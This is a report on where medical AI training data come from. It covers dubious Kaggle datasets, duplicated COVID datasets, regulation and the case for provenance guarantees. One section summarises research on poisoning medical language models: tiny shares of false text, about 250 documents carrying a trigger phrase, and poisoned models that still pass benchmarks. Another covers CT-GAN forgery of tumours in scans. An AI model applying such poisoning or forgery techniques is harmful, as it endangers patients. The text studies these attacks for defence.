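Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it online. He then matched four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Some apparently showed a girl under 18, whose consent had covered publication in that journal. The journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle had removed the dataset by July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. The page now shows an error message with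 no explanation, so a researcher who follows a link from an old paper cannot learn why the data are gone.

Something similar had already happened with photographs of children. In 2019 a retired engineer collected 2,940 of them from the internet, labelled half of the children as autistic and uploaded the collection to Kaggle. According to Smut Clyde, the news site The Transmitter counted more than 90 papers and preprints that used some version of it. After Kaggle took it down, the engineer put it on another service and other users uploaded copies, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. In April 2026 the journal *Heliyon* warned readers about a paper that had used such a copy, because of reports that the images included people without an autism diagnosis and because nothing showed that the families had consented. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy) proposes enforced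 data provenance, which could help keep such data out of the scientific record.

Careless descriptions in papers can misstate the origin of data even when the source is well known. For a 2015 competition, Kaggle gave registered contestants retinal photographs from EyePACS, an American eye-care network, and barred them from sharing the images elsewhere. Smut Clyde found that some later papers called the collection public. One of them illustrated its data with pictures from an unrelated 2012 study in Saudi Arabia, and the journal later added a citation to that study. Another gave three incompatible accounts of where its images came from: an online deposit that contains no data, the closed competition, and a set of about 100 photographs from somewhere else. Smut Clyde suspects that papermills, businesses that sell ready-made papers, wrote many of these articles. The evidence is circumstantial,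 mainly strings of irrelevant citations, but any reader can check the contradictions about the images.

### Retractions, and Kaggle's reply

Journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles based on the stroke and diabetes tables by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. *Scientific Reports* separately retracted the paper on celebrity faces on 29 June and took down its content to protect the people pictured. The journal stated in its notice that nobody could verify the dataset through its original source any longer.

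The wording of the notices is unusual because the editors treated missing provenance as sufficient grounds to withdraw a medical model from the literature, without having to show that the data were false. For two of the articles, the stated reason was that the "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed". Three earlier retractions followed the same reasoning, after the authors could not say where their data came from or whether they were accurate.

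Other publishers have moved more slowly. Elsevier, which published nine of the articles, and MDPI, which published 11, told Retraction Watch in May that they would investigate or were already investigating. Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern on every article, and they want every online tool based on the tables taken down until someone confirms where the data came from.

Kaggle replied that it relies on its users to report where data come from. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, that these datasets were meant for benchmarking and development rather than as evidence for medical decisions, and that the two tables broke no rules. When Gibson complained directly, a representative said that Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

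This defence is partly right. An invented table is fine for teaching students to build a model, and Kaggle did not write the 125 articles. But students and hospital developers download the same file from the same page, and nothing on the page shows whether the patients are real. Kaggle also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, which in Barnett's view encourages uploads of this kind. The stroke table was still available at the end of July.

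No one yet knows how common the problem is. Gibson and colleagues chose two tables because they looked suspicious and were widely used, so their results cannot be used to estimate its rate among the more than 550,000 datasets on Kaggle. The group now plans to audit 100 of them. Barnett said the aim is to learn whether the problem is enormous or they "came across a few odd ones".

### COVID-19 datasets that contained one another

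Origins can also get lost when every part of a dataset is genuine. In 2020 researchers rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* reports over 1,000 papers on chest X-rays alone. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, reviewed work that appeared between January and early October 2020. Of the 2,212 studies they started with, 62 passed their quality checks, and they judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use.

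One reported fault is the "Frankenstein dataset", which somebody has assembled from several existing datasets and released under a new name. A developer who combines it with one of those originals includes the same patients twice without knowing it.

Suppose dataset A has 1,000 X-rays and dataset B has the same 1,000 plus 500 others. A developer who doesn't know about the overlap trains a model on A and tests it on B. Two-thirds of the test images were also in the training data. If the model gets all of those right and 70% of the 500 new ones, its measured accuracy is 90%, although its accuracy on new patients will be only 70%. The developer may even report the result as external validation, meaning a test on patients from somewhere else, because the two datasets have different names.

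Roberts and colleagues also found that several teams had used X-rays of young children as examples of patients without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model trained on these images could separate the two groups by age rather than by signs of disease.

Hospitals no longer need the models covered by the review, but errors still arise in the same way. The same kind of repackaging produced the duplicates that Kirchhoff and colleagues found in 2026 among public CT and MRI scans. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who helped to develop TRIPOD+AI, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised by the Kaggle findings. He and his colleagues had found a high risk of bias in most of the COVID-19 prediction models they studied, with the worst data problems in models based on images.

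### One false token in 100,000

An attacker who poisons data wants the model to give wrong diagnoses, which nobody in these cases seems to have intended.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested how little false text it takes to poison a large language model. These models learn from large amounts of text, which software splits into tokens, pieces about the length of a word. The researchers used The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. They estimated that about 27% of its mentions of 60 medical concepts came from sources such as the open web, where nobody checks what people publish.

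They then trained their own models, some on ordinary text and others on text mixed with medical falsehoods. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, which took around 2,000 articles. Reviewers judged the poisoned model's output without knowing which model had written each answer, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

That is a modest rise, and with a p-value of about 0.04 it only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. Larger doses of false text had larger effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital comparing two models by their published scores could not have told which one had been trained on the false articles. Attempts to repair the models after training,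 for example with extra instructions or further training on good medical text, did not solve the problem.

Checking the answers worked better. Alber and colleagues' software looks for each medical claim in a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the accepted relationships between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags any answer with a claim that is missing from the graph. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The reported F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

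The check works without information about the training data, so it could protect users of a model whose makers keep their sources secret. But the graph must be correct and up to date, because a new treatment missing from it would look like misinformation. The check is also less useful for images, because no comparable database exists for looking up whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a tumour.

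### Share or number?

In the Alber experiment, the dose was a share of the training text. If an attack's success depends on that share, bigger datasets are safer because an attacker has to add more text. Reaching 0.001% of a two-trillion-token dataset would take about 40,000 articles instead of 2,000.

Later evidence suggests that this protection may be weaker than it sounds. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect language models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The effect was narrow, in that the models produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. It is still uncertain whether the same holds for subtler harms such as wrong medical advice,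 and the experiment did not involve medical images.

Abtahi and colleagues (2026), in a threat analysis of data poisoning in health care AI, extend this idea to medicine. They conclude that an attacker who controls 100 to 500 samples can compromise a medical model regardless of the size of its dataset, often with a success rate above 60%. They took these numbers from other researchers' studies, not from new experiments, and those studies tested different kinds of model and defined success differently. The range is therefore reasonable grounds for concern, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to a particular chest X-ray model.

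Other figures in the analysis have less evidence behind them. The six to 12 months a hospital would take to detect an attack, if it ever did, is the researchers' own estimate. The figure of 50 to 200 hospitals affected through one compromised supplier comes from a hypothetical scenario. The case in which false records enter the training data through ordinary clinical visits, without anyone breaking into a computer, is also hypothetical. Such scenarios are useful for planning defences, but they are conjecture, and it would be wrong to quote them as measurements alongside Alber's results.

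They also argue, without relying on the numbers, that privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR can help an attacker go undetected. An analyst may need to compare patients across many hospitals to notice a pattern of false records, and these laws restrict such comparisons.

### Scans with added and erased tumours

An attacker could also change a single patient's scan without altering the model. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them. Three radiologists who did not know the experiment's purpose diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour, and found no cancer in 94% of those from which the software had erased one.

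The researchers then told the radiologists about the alterations and asked them to look at more scans. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours as real and missed 87% of the erased ones. An AI system for lung cancer screening was wrong about every altered scan. Three radiologists are too few for precise percentages, but one careless reader is unlikely to account for errors on this scale.

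With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that they could intercept and change scans on its working network. The scanner did not sign its images, so the computers that received them could not detect changes. If the scanner signed its images digitally, this would largely solve the problem, even when a false tumour looks convincing to a person.

Image-making software has improved a great deal since 2019, and using it no longer takes a specialist team. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes a study in which neither doctors nor AI could reliably detect fake radiology images, and quotes its conclusion that large language models can now generate "highly realistic radiographs". Mirsky's team changed real scans, so an original existed for comparison, but a wholly generated X-ray has no original and no patient. Whoever made it can still hash and sign it like any other file.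 Only a check for evidence that a known scanner produced the image would expose it.

Researchers made all of these alterations, and none of the studies documents a criminal who changed a scan to harm a patient. The experiments show that the attack is possible and that experts are poor at spotting it, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Finding 250 poisoned images in a million

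If experts can miss altered images even when they are looking for them, a spot check of a large dataset may not offer much protection. Suppose a developer has a million X-rays from many hospitals, and 250 of them, or one in 4,000, are poisoned. A radiologist examines 1,000 at random. Each image has a 0.99975 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is about 0.99975<sup>1000</sup>, or 78%. The sample contains at least one poisoned image only about 22% of the time.

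That estimate assumes the radiologist recognises every poisoned image. If half of them look normal, the chance of finding one falls to about 12%. Even with perfect recognition, the radiologist would have to examine around 12,000 images to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Now suppose the developer has a record of who contributed each image. Each of the 200 contributors supplied 5,000 X-rays, and one of them supplied all the poisoned images. One in 20 of that contributor's images is poisoned.

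| Images examined | Number | Chance of finding at least one poisoned image |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole dataset | 1,000 | 22% |
| Random sample of the whole dataset | 12,000 | 95% |
| Five from each contributor | 1,000 | 23% |
| Random sample from the guilty contributor only | 100 | 99% |

Surprisingly, knowing the contributors hardly helps if the developer has no idea which of them to suspect (third row), because spreading the same 1,000 checks evenly across all 200 is little better than choosing at random. The record becomes valuable once the developer has reason to suspect a particular hospital, such as news that someone has broken into its computers or an unusual rate of cancer in its labels.

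Provenance also helps a developer who has found one poisoned image and still has 249 to find among a million. Without it, the developer would have to have every image read, which at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A developer who knows who contributed the poisoned image can set aside that contributor's 5,000 images the same day and have a radiologist read them in about 42 hours.

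The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the 250 images across all 200 contributors, since each would then have only one or two. It also disappears if the name in the record is false, for example because the attacker uploaded the images through another hospital's account.

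## Provenance records and audit trails that do not use a ledger

Developers, hospitals and regulators already have many ways to record where medical data came from and who handled them. Some are documents for people to read, and others are records that software can process. A few newer systems try to track a model from the first scan to daily use. The law requires some of this record-keeping in Europe and the United States, although the main European duties have not taken effect and an important American one is about to end.

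### Documents for readers

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 and borrowed the name from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave.

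A model card is a similar document for a finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a short account of a model's intended use, its performance for different groups of people and the data behind it. They asked developers who could not fully describe their training data to provide a minimum of information about it.

Both formats were general, and Imanov and colleagues argue that they do not specifically cover things that matter in medicine, such as how well de-identification worked, how clinicians settled disagreements about labels, or why values are missing. A missing blood test may mean that a doctor thought the patient too well to need one, and a model can learn from that gap.

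The two Kaggle tables scored zero for data origin on TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models. Under the checklist, a paper should give the sources of its development and evaluation data separately and explain why they were chosen. It should also give the recruitment dates, the number and location of the centres, and how the data were prepared and checked.

The checklist makes it easy to spot an empty description, as it did with those tables, but it is much less useful for detecting a false one. An author can complete the item by writing "health records from two Danish hospitals, 2015 to 2019" even if the hospitals supplied nothing.

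Kalokyri and colleagues criticize datasheets and model cards on more practical grounds. People fill them in by hand after the work is finished, and software can't easily compare free-text documents.

### Records that software can read

The W3C's PROV model, with its entities, activities and agents, solves the problem of free text. In PROV's own notation, the history of the Boston man's X-ray might look like this, with made-up times and shortened, made-up hashes:

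```
entity(ex:archiveFile, [ex:format="DICOM", ex:sha256="9c41..."])
entity(ex:cleanFile, [ex:format="DICOM", ex:sha256="07be..."])
entity(ex:picture, [ex:format="JPG", ex:sha256="e5d2..."])
agent(ex:datasetTeam)

activity(ex:deidentify, 2018-03-05T10:00:00, 2018-03-05T10:01:00)
used(ex:deidentify, ex:archiveFile, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:cleanFile, ex:deidentify, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:deidentify, ex:datasetTeam, -)
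wasDerivedFrom(ex:cleanFile, ex:archiveFile)

activity(ex:convert, 2018-06-11T14:30:00, 2018-06-11T14:31:00)
used(ex:convert, ex:cleanFile, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:picture, ex:convert, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:convert, ex:datasetTeam, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:picture, ex:cleanFile)
```

The first four lines name three files and the team that handled them. The second block records that the team produced a clean file by removing the identifiers from the archive file, and the third records the conversion to JPG. A dash marks an optional detail that the writer left out. A program can follow the links from the picture back to the archive file.

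Pina, Kunstmann and colleagues (2025) give a similar record in *DLProv* for a flower photograph that someone called Alice has cropped. They prefer linked statements to ordinary log files, which list events chronologically and often leave the reader to work out which step produced which file.

An outsider can check only part of the X-ray's record. A developer who downloads the JPG can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the third line. The developer can do the same for the clean DICOM file if they have access to it. But the archive file contains the man's name and stays in the hospital, so the developer has to take its hash and the whole de-identification step on trust.

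Hospital systems increasingly exchange patient data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a medical record into small units called resources. One of these, *Provenance*, is based on the W3C model. It records who or what created or changed particular resources, when, and from which sources, and it can include a digital signature. Another, *AuditEvent*, is a security log entry that records an attempt to read, create, change or delete something, and whether the attempt succeeded.

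If a doctor views an X-ray report without changing it, the system should write an AuditEvent but doesn't need to write a Provenance resource. A correction to the report would justify both. The general standard doesn't require every hospital to produce either, so how much history arrives with a record depends on local rules and software.

DICOM files can hold digital signatures too. The signer lists the parts of the file that the signature covers, such as the pixels, so archive staff can correct a tag outside that list without invalidating the signature. The standard has one kind of signature for the machine that makes an image and another for the person who approves it. The scanner in Mirsky's experiment lacked the first kind.

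A signed image usually loses its signature when it is added to a dataset. De-identification changes parts of the file that the signature may cover, and an ordinary JPG has no place for a DICOM signature. The dataset's makers can sign the new file, but their signature is evidence only that the file came from them, so users still have to trust them that the image came from a scanner.

### Systems that follow a model from data to use

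Kalokyri and colleagues built a program, AIPassport, to fill in most of their AI Model Passport automatically. It runs alongside the developer's code and combines existing tools. Git versions the code, DVC versions the data files, and MLflow records training settings and results. The developer still has to enter the model's purpose, ownership and possible misuse by hand.

The team tried the program on a model that outlines suspected tumours in MRI scans of the prostate. The data came from ProCAncer-I, a European project with more than 14,300 patients and 9.5 million images. The resulting record runs from the conversion of the DICOM files to the settings and score of the trained model. This is the most realistic trial of the three systems described here, but it only demonstrated that the program could produce such a record. The researchers did not test whether an outsider could use the record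 to catch an altered file. They call the program open source, although only members of the project could get the code when the paper came out. The program can't yet handle federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their data.

AIPassport identifies scripts and data files by their MD5 checksums. MD5 still catches accidental damage, but since 2004 cryptographers have known how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum. A dishonest record keeper could prepare two versions of a file, record the checksum they share, and later swap one for the other. Using SHA-256 would remove this weakness.

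Imanov and colleagues designed TeMLM for language models that process clinical notes. It consists of a datasheet, a model card and a log of events. For each event, the developer has to record at least the following:

| Event | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Extraction from the hospital's system | Source system, search query, time, filters, hash of the output |
| De-identification | Version of the method, patterns searched for, share of notes reviewed by hand, hash of the output |
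| Clean-up of the text | Rules, language filters, method of splitting text into tokens, hash of the output |
| Labelling | Version of the guideline, annotators, rule for settling disagreements, measured agreement |
| Division into training and test data | Unit of division (patient or visit), random seed, results of a check for overlap |
| Training | Settings, version of the code, computing environment, saved models |
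| Evaluation | Version of the dataset, definitions of the measures, confidence intervals, review of errors |
| Release | Licence, documents, signed checksums, policy for withdrawal |

Readers could use the log to answer many of the questions that the public chest X-ray collections leave open. TeMLM also has a completeness score, which is the share of mandatory fields that are filled in and version-stamped. A developer who completes 38 of 40 fields scores 95%, and Imanov and colleagues recommend releasing a model only at 100%. But a false entry raises the score as much as a true one. Imanov and colleagues warn of "transparency theater", impressive documentation that nobody verifies or updates, and propose tying each statement to a logged event. That should help to catch outdated documents, but it helps less when the same person writes both the document and the log.

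The paper's worked example is hard to treat as evidence because it uses 498,000 synthetic notes and reports performance figures that the paper itself calls "realistic, literature-aligned placeholders" to be replaced with real results. The paper also gives the same overlap rates, from 6.2% down to 0.2%, as percentages of the training notes in one table and of the test notes in another. Both are unlikely to be right, since the training set is nearly five times as large as the test set. Readers can spot this kind of mistake because the tables are public, but the completeness score would not have revealed it.

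DLProv has better measurements, though none come from medicine. It records each step while a model trains, stores the results in a database and exports a PROV document that can accompany the finished model. Pina and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (a collection of small pictures of everyday things) and a program that transcribes handwriting.

In the first two trials, recording with DLProv added at most 1.4% to the running time, while MLflow added 4.3% to 5.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because in some early runs on CIFAR-100, training took longer without DLProv than with it, until the researchers limited which parts of the processor the program could use. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers can keep records without slowing training much.

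Pina and colleagues also listed 12 questions that a provenance record should help to answer, such as who trained a model and how they prepared the data. When they asked which data had trained their CIFAR-100 model, the answer was a file path, `temp_cifar100/train.npz`. Someone who has only the path can't tell whether the file has been replaced since, but could if the record also included a hash of the file.

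The handwriting trial shows why a hospital might want such a record. Changing one setting from 0.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy on a sample from 6.25% to 8.59%. The researchers wondered whether their settings differed from those used in training, but they could not find out because the borrowed model came without provenance. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can easily have the same problem.

Kalokyri's team and Pina's team each published a table comparing their own system with others on criteria they had chosen. In each table, only the publishing team's system met every criterion.

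### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two articles that directly address provenance. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much diagnostic software.

Article 10 covers the data used to build a system. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have procedures covering how it collected the data, where they came from and how it labelled and cleaned them. If the data are personal, the procedures must also cover the original purpose of collection. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended use. An annex requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the provenance of the training data and to include signed test reports. Neither the article nor the annex requires a hash or signature for a dataset, so an official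 who reads the documentation will see the provider's description and may have to ask for more to check it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that the provider and the hospital can spot risks and monitor performance once a system is in use. When a model reads a patient's X-ray, a useful log entry would give the time, the model version, the hash of the image and the finding, though the Act doesn't prescribe these fields for medical tools. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but Article 12 doesn't require that an outsider be able to detect later changes to them. It still comes closer than Article 10 to requiring a checkable record, because software writes the log as events happen.

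Neither duty applies to diagnostic tools yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, to which the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. The 2024 Act counted medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to most diagnostic AI. Even that may change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law.

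The delay was partly due to late technical standards. These are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specific instructions, and could settle what a proper log contains. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies had published one by October 2026, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay has not removed the duties. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament described the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mostly bought time. Raposo means this as a complaint, since Raposo believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but it also supports the view that the duties remain.

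Hospitals may have duties of their own. Mathes and colleagues point out that a clinic can become a provider under the Act if it modifies a general-purpose language model or runs one in-house. It would then have to document data that another company collected. (European law may also oblige a hospital or company to erase personal data, which complicates any plan to keep permanent records.)

### What American law requires

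In the United States, FDA reviews many diagnostic tools before they go on sale. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft recommends that applicants explain how they collected, processed, labelled, stored and used their data, and how they kept test data separate from development data. It also includes an example model card. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and applicants who follow this draft are again describing their data. But unlike someone reading a datasheet, an FDA reviewer can ask questions and reject an application if the answers are poor.

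FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, comes much closer to requiring a checkable record. Companies must keep secure, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not hide earlier entries, and FDA inspectors can review and copy those trails.

The rule has been in place since 1997, but it covers only records that other FDA rules already require, such as those from clinical trials and manufacturing. It generally doesn't cover a hospital's ordinary X-ray archive, so a developer may have a complete audit trail from the day the images arrived but none for the years before. In 2003 the FDA also said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement. An "electronic signature" under the rule can be a user name and password, which wouldn't let an outsider check a file the way a digital signature does.

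A third American rule was meant for the doctors who use the tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, certified health record software offering a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". These included who had built and paid for the tool, the data used to train it, its known risks and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the attributes had to be in plain language, available directly or through a link, and include descriptions of both training and test data. More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

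That requirement will soon end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and the whole AI "model card" (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

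The law firm Reed Smith says the office justified its proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. It is reasonable to ask for evidence of utility when a rule costs developers money, but the requirement was only about a year old, so there had been little time to gather any. Doctors may well have ignored the descriptions, though researchers, hospital buyers and safety committees could still have used them. Vendors can still publish the same information, and hospitals can require it by contract.

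The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also moves certified software further towards FHIR. More systems may therefore be able to exchange Provenance resources, although the duty to describe the training data ends.

### What vendors disclose

Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, asked developers of medical AI to complete a long questionnaire and then interviewed them. They scored the answers to 67 questions for completeness. Three tools qualified. One detected cancer in tissue images, one checked the position of tubes on X-rays, and one looked for cancer on X-rays and was already on sale. They scored 59%, 67% and 67%.

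The answers about training data are more informative than the totals. The developer of the tissue tool had mixed a public dataset with data bought from a broker and did not know when the images had been collected. The developer of the tube-checking tool had used an open dataset and did not know its dates, which X-ray machines were used or how the labels were made. The company behind the tool on sale said business constraints prevented it from disclosing where or when it had obtained the data.

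Three companies that volunteered for a transparency survey can't represent the industry, and they are probably more open than most. In 2024, Fehr and colleagues examined what the makers of 14 radiology AI products sold in Europe had made public. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and training data were among the main gaps. This study is a better guide than the survey to what a hospital can learn before it contacts a vendor, but its sample is still small and it is now two years old.

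A regulator can order a company that is keeping the origin of its data secret to disclose it, perhaps in confidence. But the first two developers could not have described the origin of their data properly, whatever the law required, because they received the data without that information. In such cases, a duty to disclose would help only if it led developers to demand provenance from brokers and dataset makers, or to buy elsewhere.

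### The keeper of a record can change it

The keeper of a record can often replace it with a false one that passes the same checks. In a system like DLProv, anyone with write access to the database could alter the stored history before exporting the PROV document, and software would process the altered version without reporting an error.

Git, which AIPassport uses for code, offers some protection against tampering. Each saved version includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old version changes the hash of every later one. But whoever controls the main copy can replace the whole sequence with a new, consistent one. Someone who had kept an earlier copy, or just its latest hash, would notice the difference, while a hospital that started using the model afterwards would not.

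The keeper of a record can also mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that are all right about 80% of the time and tests each of them on 100 X-rays. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best score will be about 87% by luck alone. A record of only the best model will show that score and a correct training history, but not the other 19 models. Kalokyri and colleagues limit the passport to the final model because storing every attempt would take too much space and effort. DLProv can keep all the attempts, but the user decides what to capture and can export the history of just one.

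Copies held by outsiders make it riskier for the keeper of a provenance record to rewrite it. FDA may have a copy of the developer's application, a journal may have published the dataset's description, and users may have downloaded a signed list of checksums. Each copy shows what the keeper said on a particular date, so others can use it to challenge a later version that contradicts it. Only some datasets have such copies, and a hospital that wants to compare versions must first know that an earlier one exists and who has it.

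## Whether a diagnostic tool needs a provenance guarantee

The risk that a developer or hospital will rewrite its own provenance record matters only if somebody needs the record to be right. The case for a provenance guarantee has four premises:

1. Faults in the origin or handling of data cause diagnostic errors.
2. Some of these faults survive testing of the finished model.
3. A record of origin lets somebody find the faults or trace their effects.
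4. A record that its keeper can alter is not enough.

If all four are true, people who rely on a diagnostic tool have a reason to want a provenance guarantee, though they may have better uses for the money. Some would reject the approach because they think hospitals should judge a tool by how well it works on patients, regardless of its provenance.

### From faulty data to a wrong diagnosis

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that changed only the data. When Zech and colleagues shifted pneumonia cases from one hospital's share of the training set to the other's, their model did worse at a third hospital. Radiologists missed the cancer when Mirsky's team erased tumours from CT scans.

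It is harder to find a patient injured by such a fault. None of the cases of untraceable data described earlier includes a confirmed injury, and some well-known failures of medical AI have no obvious connection with provenance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They also cite an analysis that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls, but companies recall devices for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many faults began in the data.

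Defenders of the premise can reply that injuries from bad data are hard to trace without records. That is true, but it isn't evidence that such injuries occur. The premise holds as a claim that bad data can cause injuries, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

The poisoned language models that Alber and colleagues trained illustrate the second premise, because they did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A sceptic could answer that the benchmarks were too easy. Reviewers did notice more harmful content in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models', so a better test would have exposed the fault.

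Even a good test includes a limited number of patients, so it can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model misses pneumonia whenever an X-ray contains a certain mark, which appears on one image in 10,000. A trial with 5,000 patients has about a 39% chance of including even one such image, and a single missed case would look like an ordinary error. The trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including one. If the model reads a million X-rays a year, about 100 of them will have the mark. An attacker who chose the mark could also keep it out of X-rays until the trial ended.

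A larger sample doesn't help if the training and test data share a labelling error, as in the earlier example of the ten missed patients.

### What a record adds, and who might alter it

In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) call detailed provenance "a crucial safeguard against research fraud" and an auditable history of the data an ethical requirement. This is a review article's recommendation, not an experimental result, but the reasoning is plausible because a fraudster who has to name a hospital, a scanner and a date gives investigators details they can check with the hospital.

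Records also help people find out how far a known fault has spread. Gibson and colleagues could count 125 studies built on the stroke and diabetes tables because they could match the articles to the tables. If the articles had described their data only as "patient records", journals would not know which ones to investigate.

However, a record seldom reveals a fault that nobody suspects. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned X-rays in a million, a list of contributors hardly improved the developer's chances of finding the bad images until there was a reason to suspect one of the contributors. After deleting the bad images, the developer still has to retrain any model that learned from them and repeat the tests. The third premise is therefore much stronger for tracing faults than for finding them, and a developer who mainly wants to find them may do better to pay radiologists to check more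 images.

The fourth premise has the least support from real cases. Even an honest paragraph about where the Kaggle tables came from would have been a great improvement, and nobody has shown that anyone later rewrote a provenance record. Record keepers also have reasons to be honest, since they could lose their jobs or a lawsuit if an outsider's old copy contradicted the rewritten record.

Successful tampering leaves little to find, so the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring. More importantly, the motive to tamper changes over time. A developer gains little from rewriting the history of a model that works well, but may gain a great deal after a patient dies, which is also when outsiders most want to consult the record. The fourth premise holds where the record's keeper stands to lose from the truth and nobody else has a copy.

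### Judging a tool by its results

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* cites the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. *“Just” accuracy?* describes London as valuing proven accuracy most in a medical AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly concludes that doctors can appraise AI tools they supervise in much the same way as other empirical evidence.

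In the debate over whether doctors need an explanation of how a model reaches its answers, the argument that they don't need one extends easily to provenance. If doctors can prescribe lithium without knowing why it works, they can presumably use a model without knowing which X-rays it was trained on.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays. The maker of the first can trace every training image to a scanner and every label to a named radiologist, and outsiders can check the whole record. In a randomised trial at 12 hospitals, doctors using this tool find no more cancers than doctors without it, and they send more healthy people for biopsies. The maker of the second tool bought its images from a broker that has since closed, and does not know where the broker got them. In a trial of the same design, doctors using the second tool find a fifth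 more early cancers with no increase in unnecessary biopsies.

The hospital should buy the second tool. The first tool's record may help its maker work out what went wrong, for example if nearly all the training images came from one kind of scanner, but even a perfect history of the training data is not enough to justify using a tool on patients. A hospital can sometimes use a tool without such a history.

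However, the hospital would be relying entirely on the second trial. If the maker ran the trial and quietly dropped 40 patients whose cancers the tool had missed, the hospital might have bought a bad tool. It therefore needs provenance for the trial data, showing that the patients existed, that the results include all of them and that nobody changed their diagnoses afterwards.

If the patients in a trial had their X-rays after the maker finished the model, those X-rays cannot have been in its training data. But if the researchers tested the model on stored images, some of them might have been in the broker's collection. The maker has no list to compare them with, so nobody could be sure that the test was external validation. The objection that hospitals should rely on external validation instead of provenance therefore works best for tests on new patients, because with old images hospitals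 need some provenance to know that the validation is external.

### How many tools have passed such a trial?

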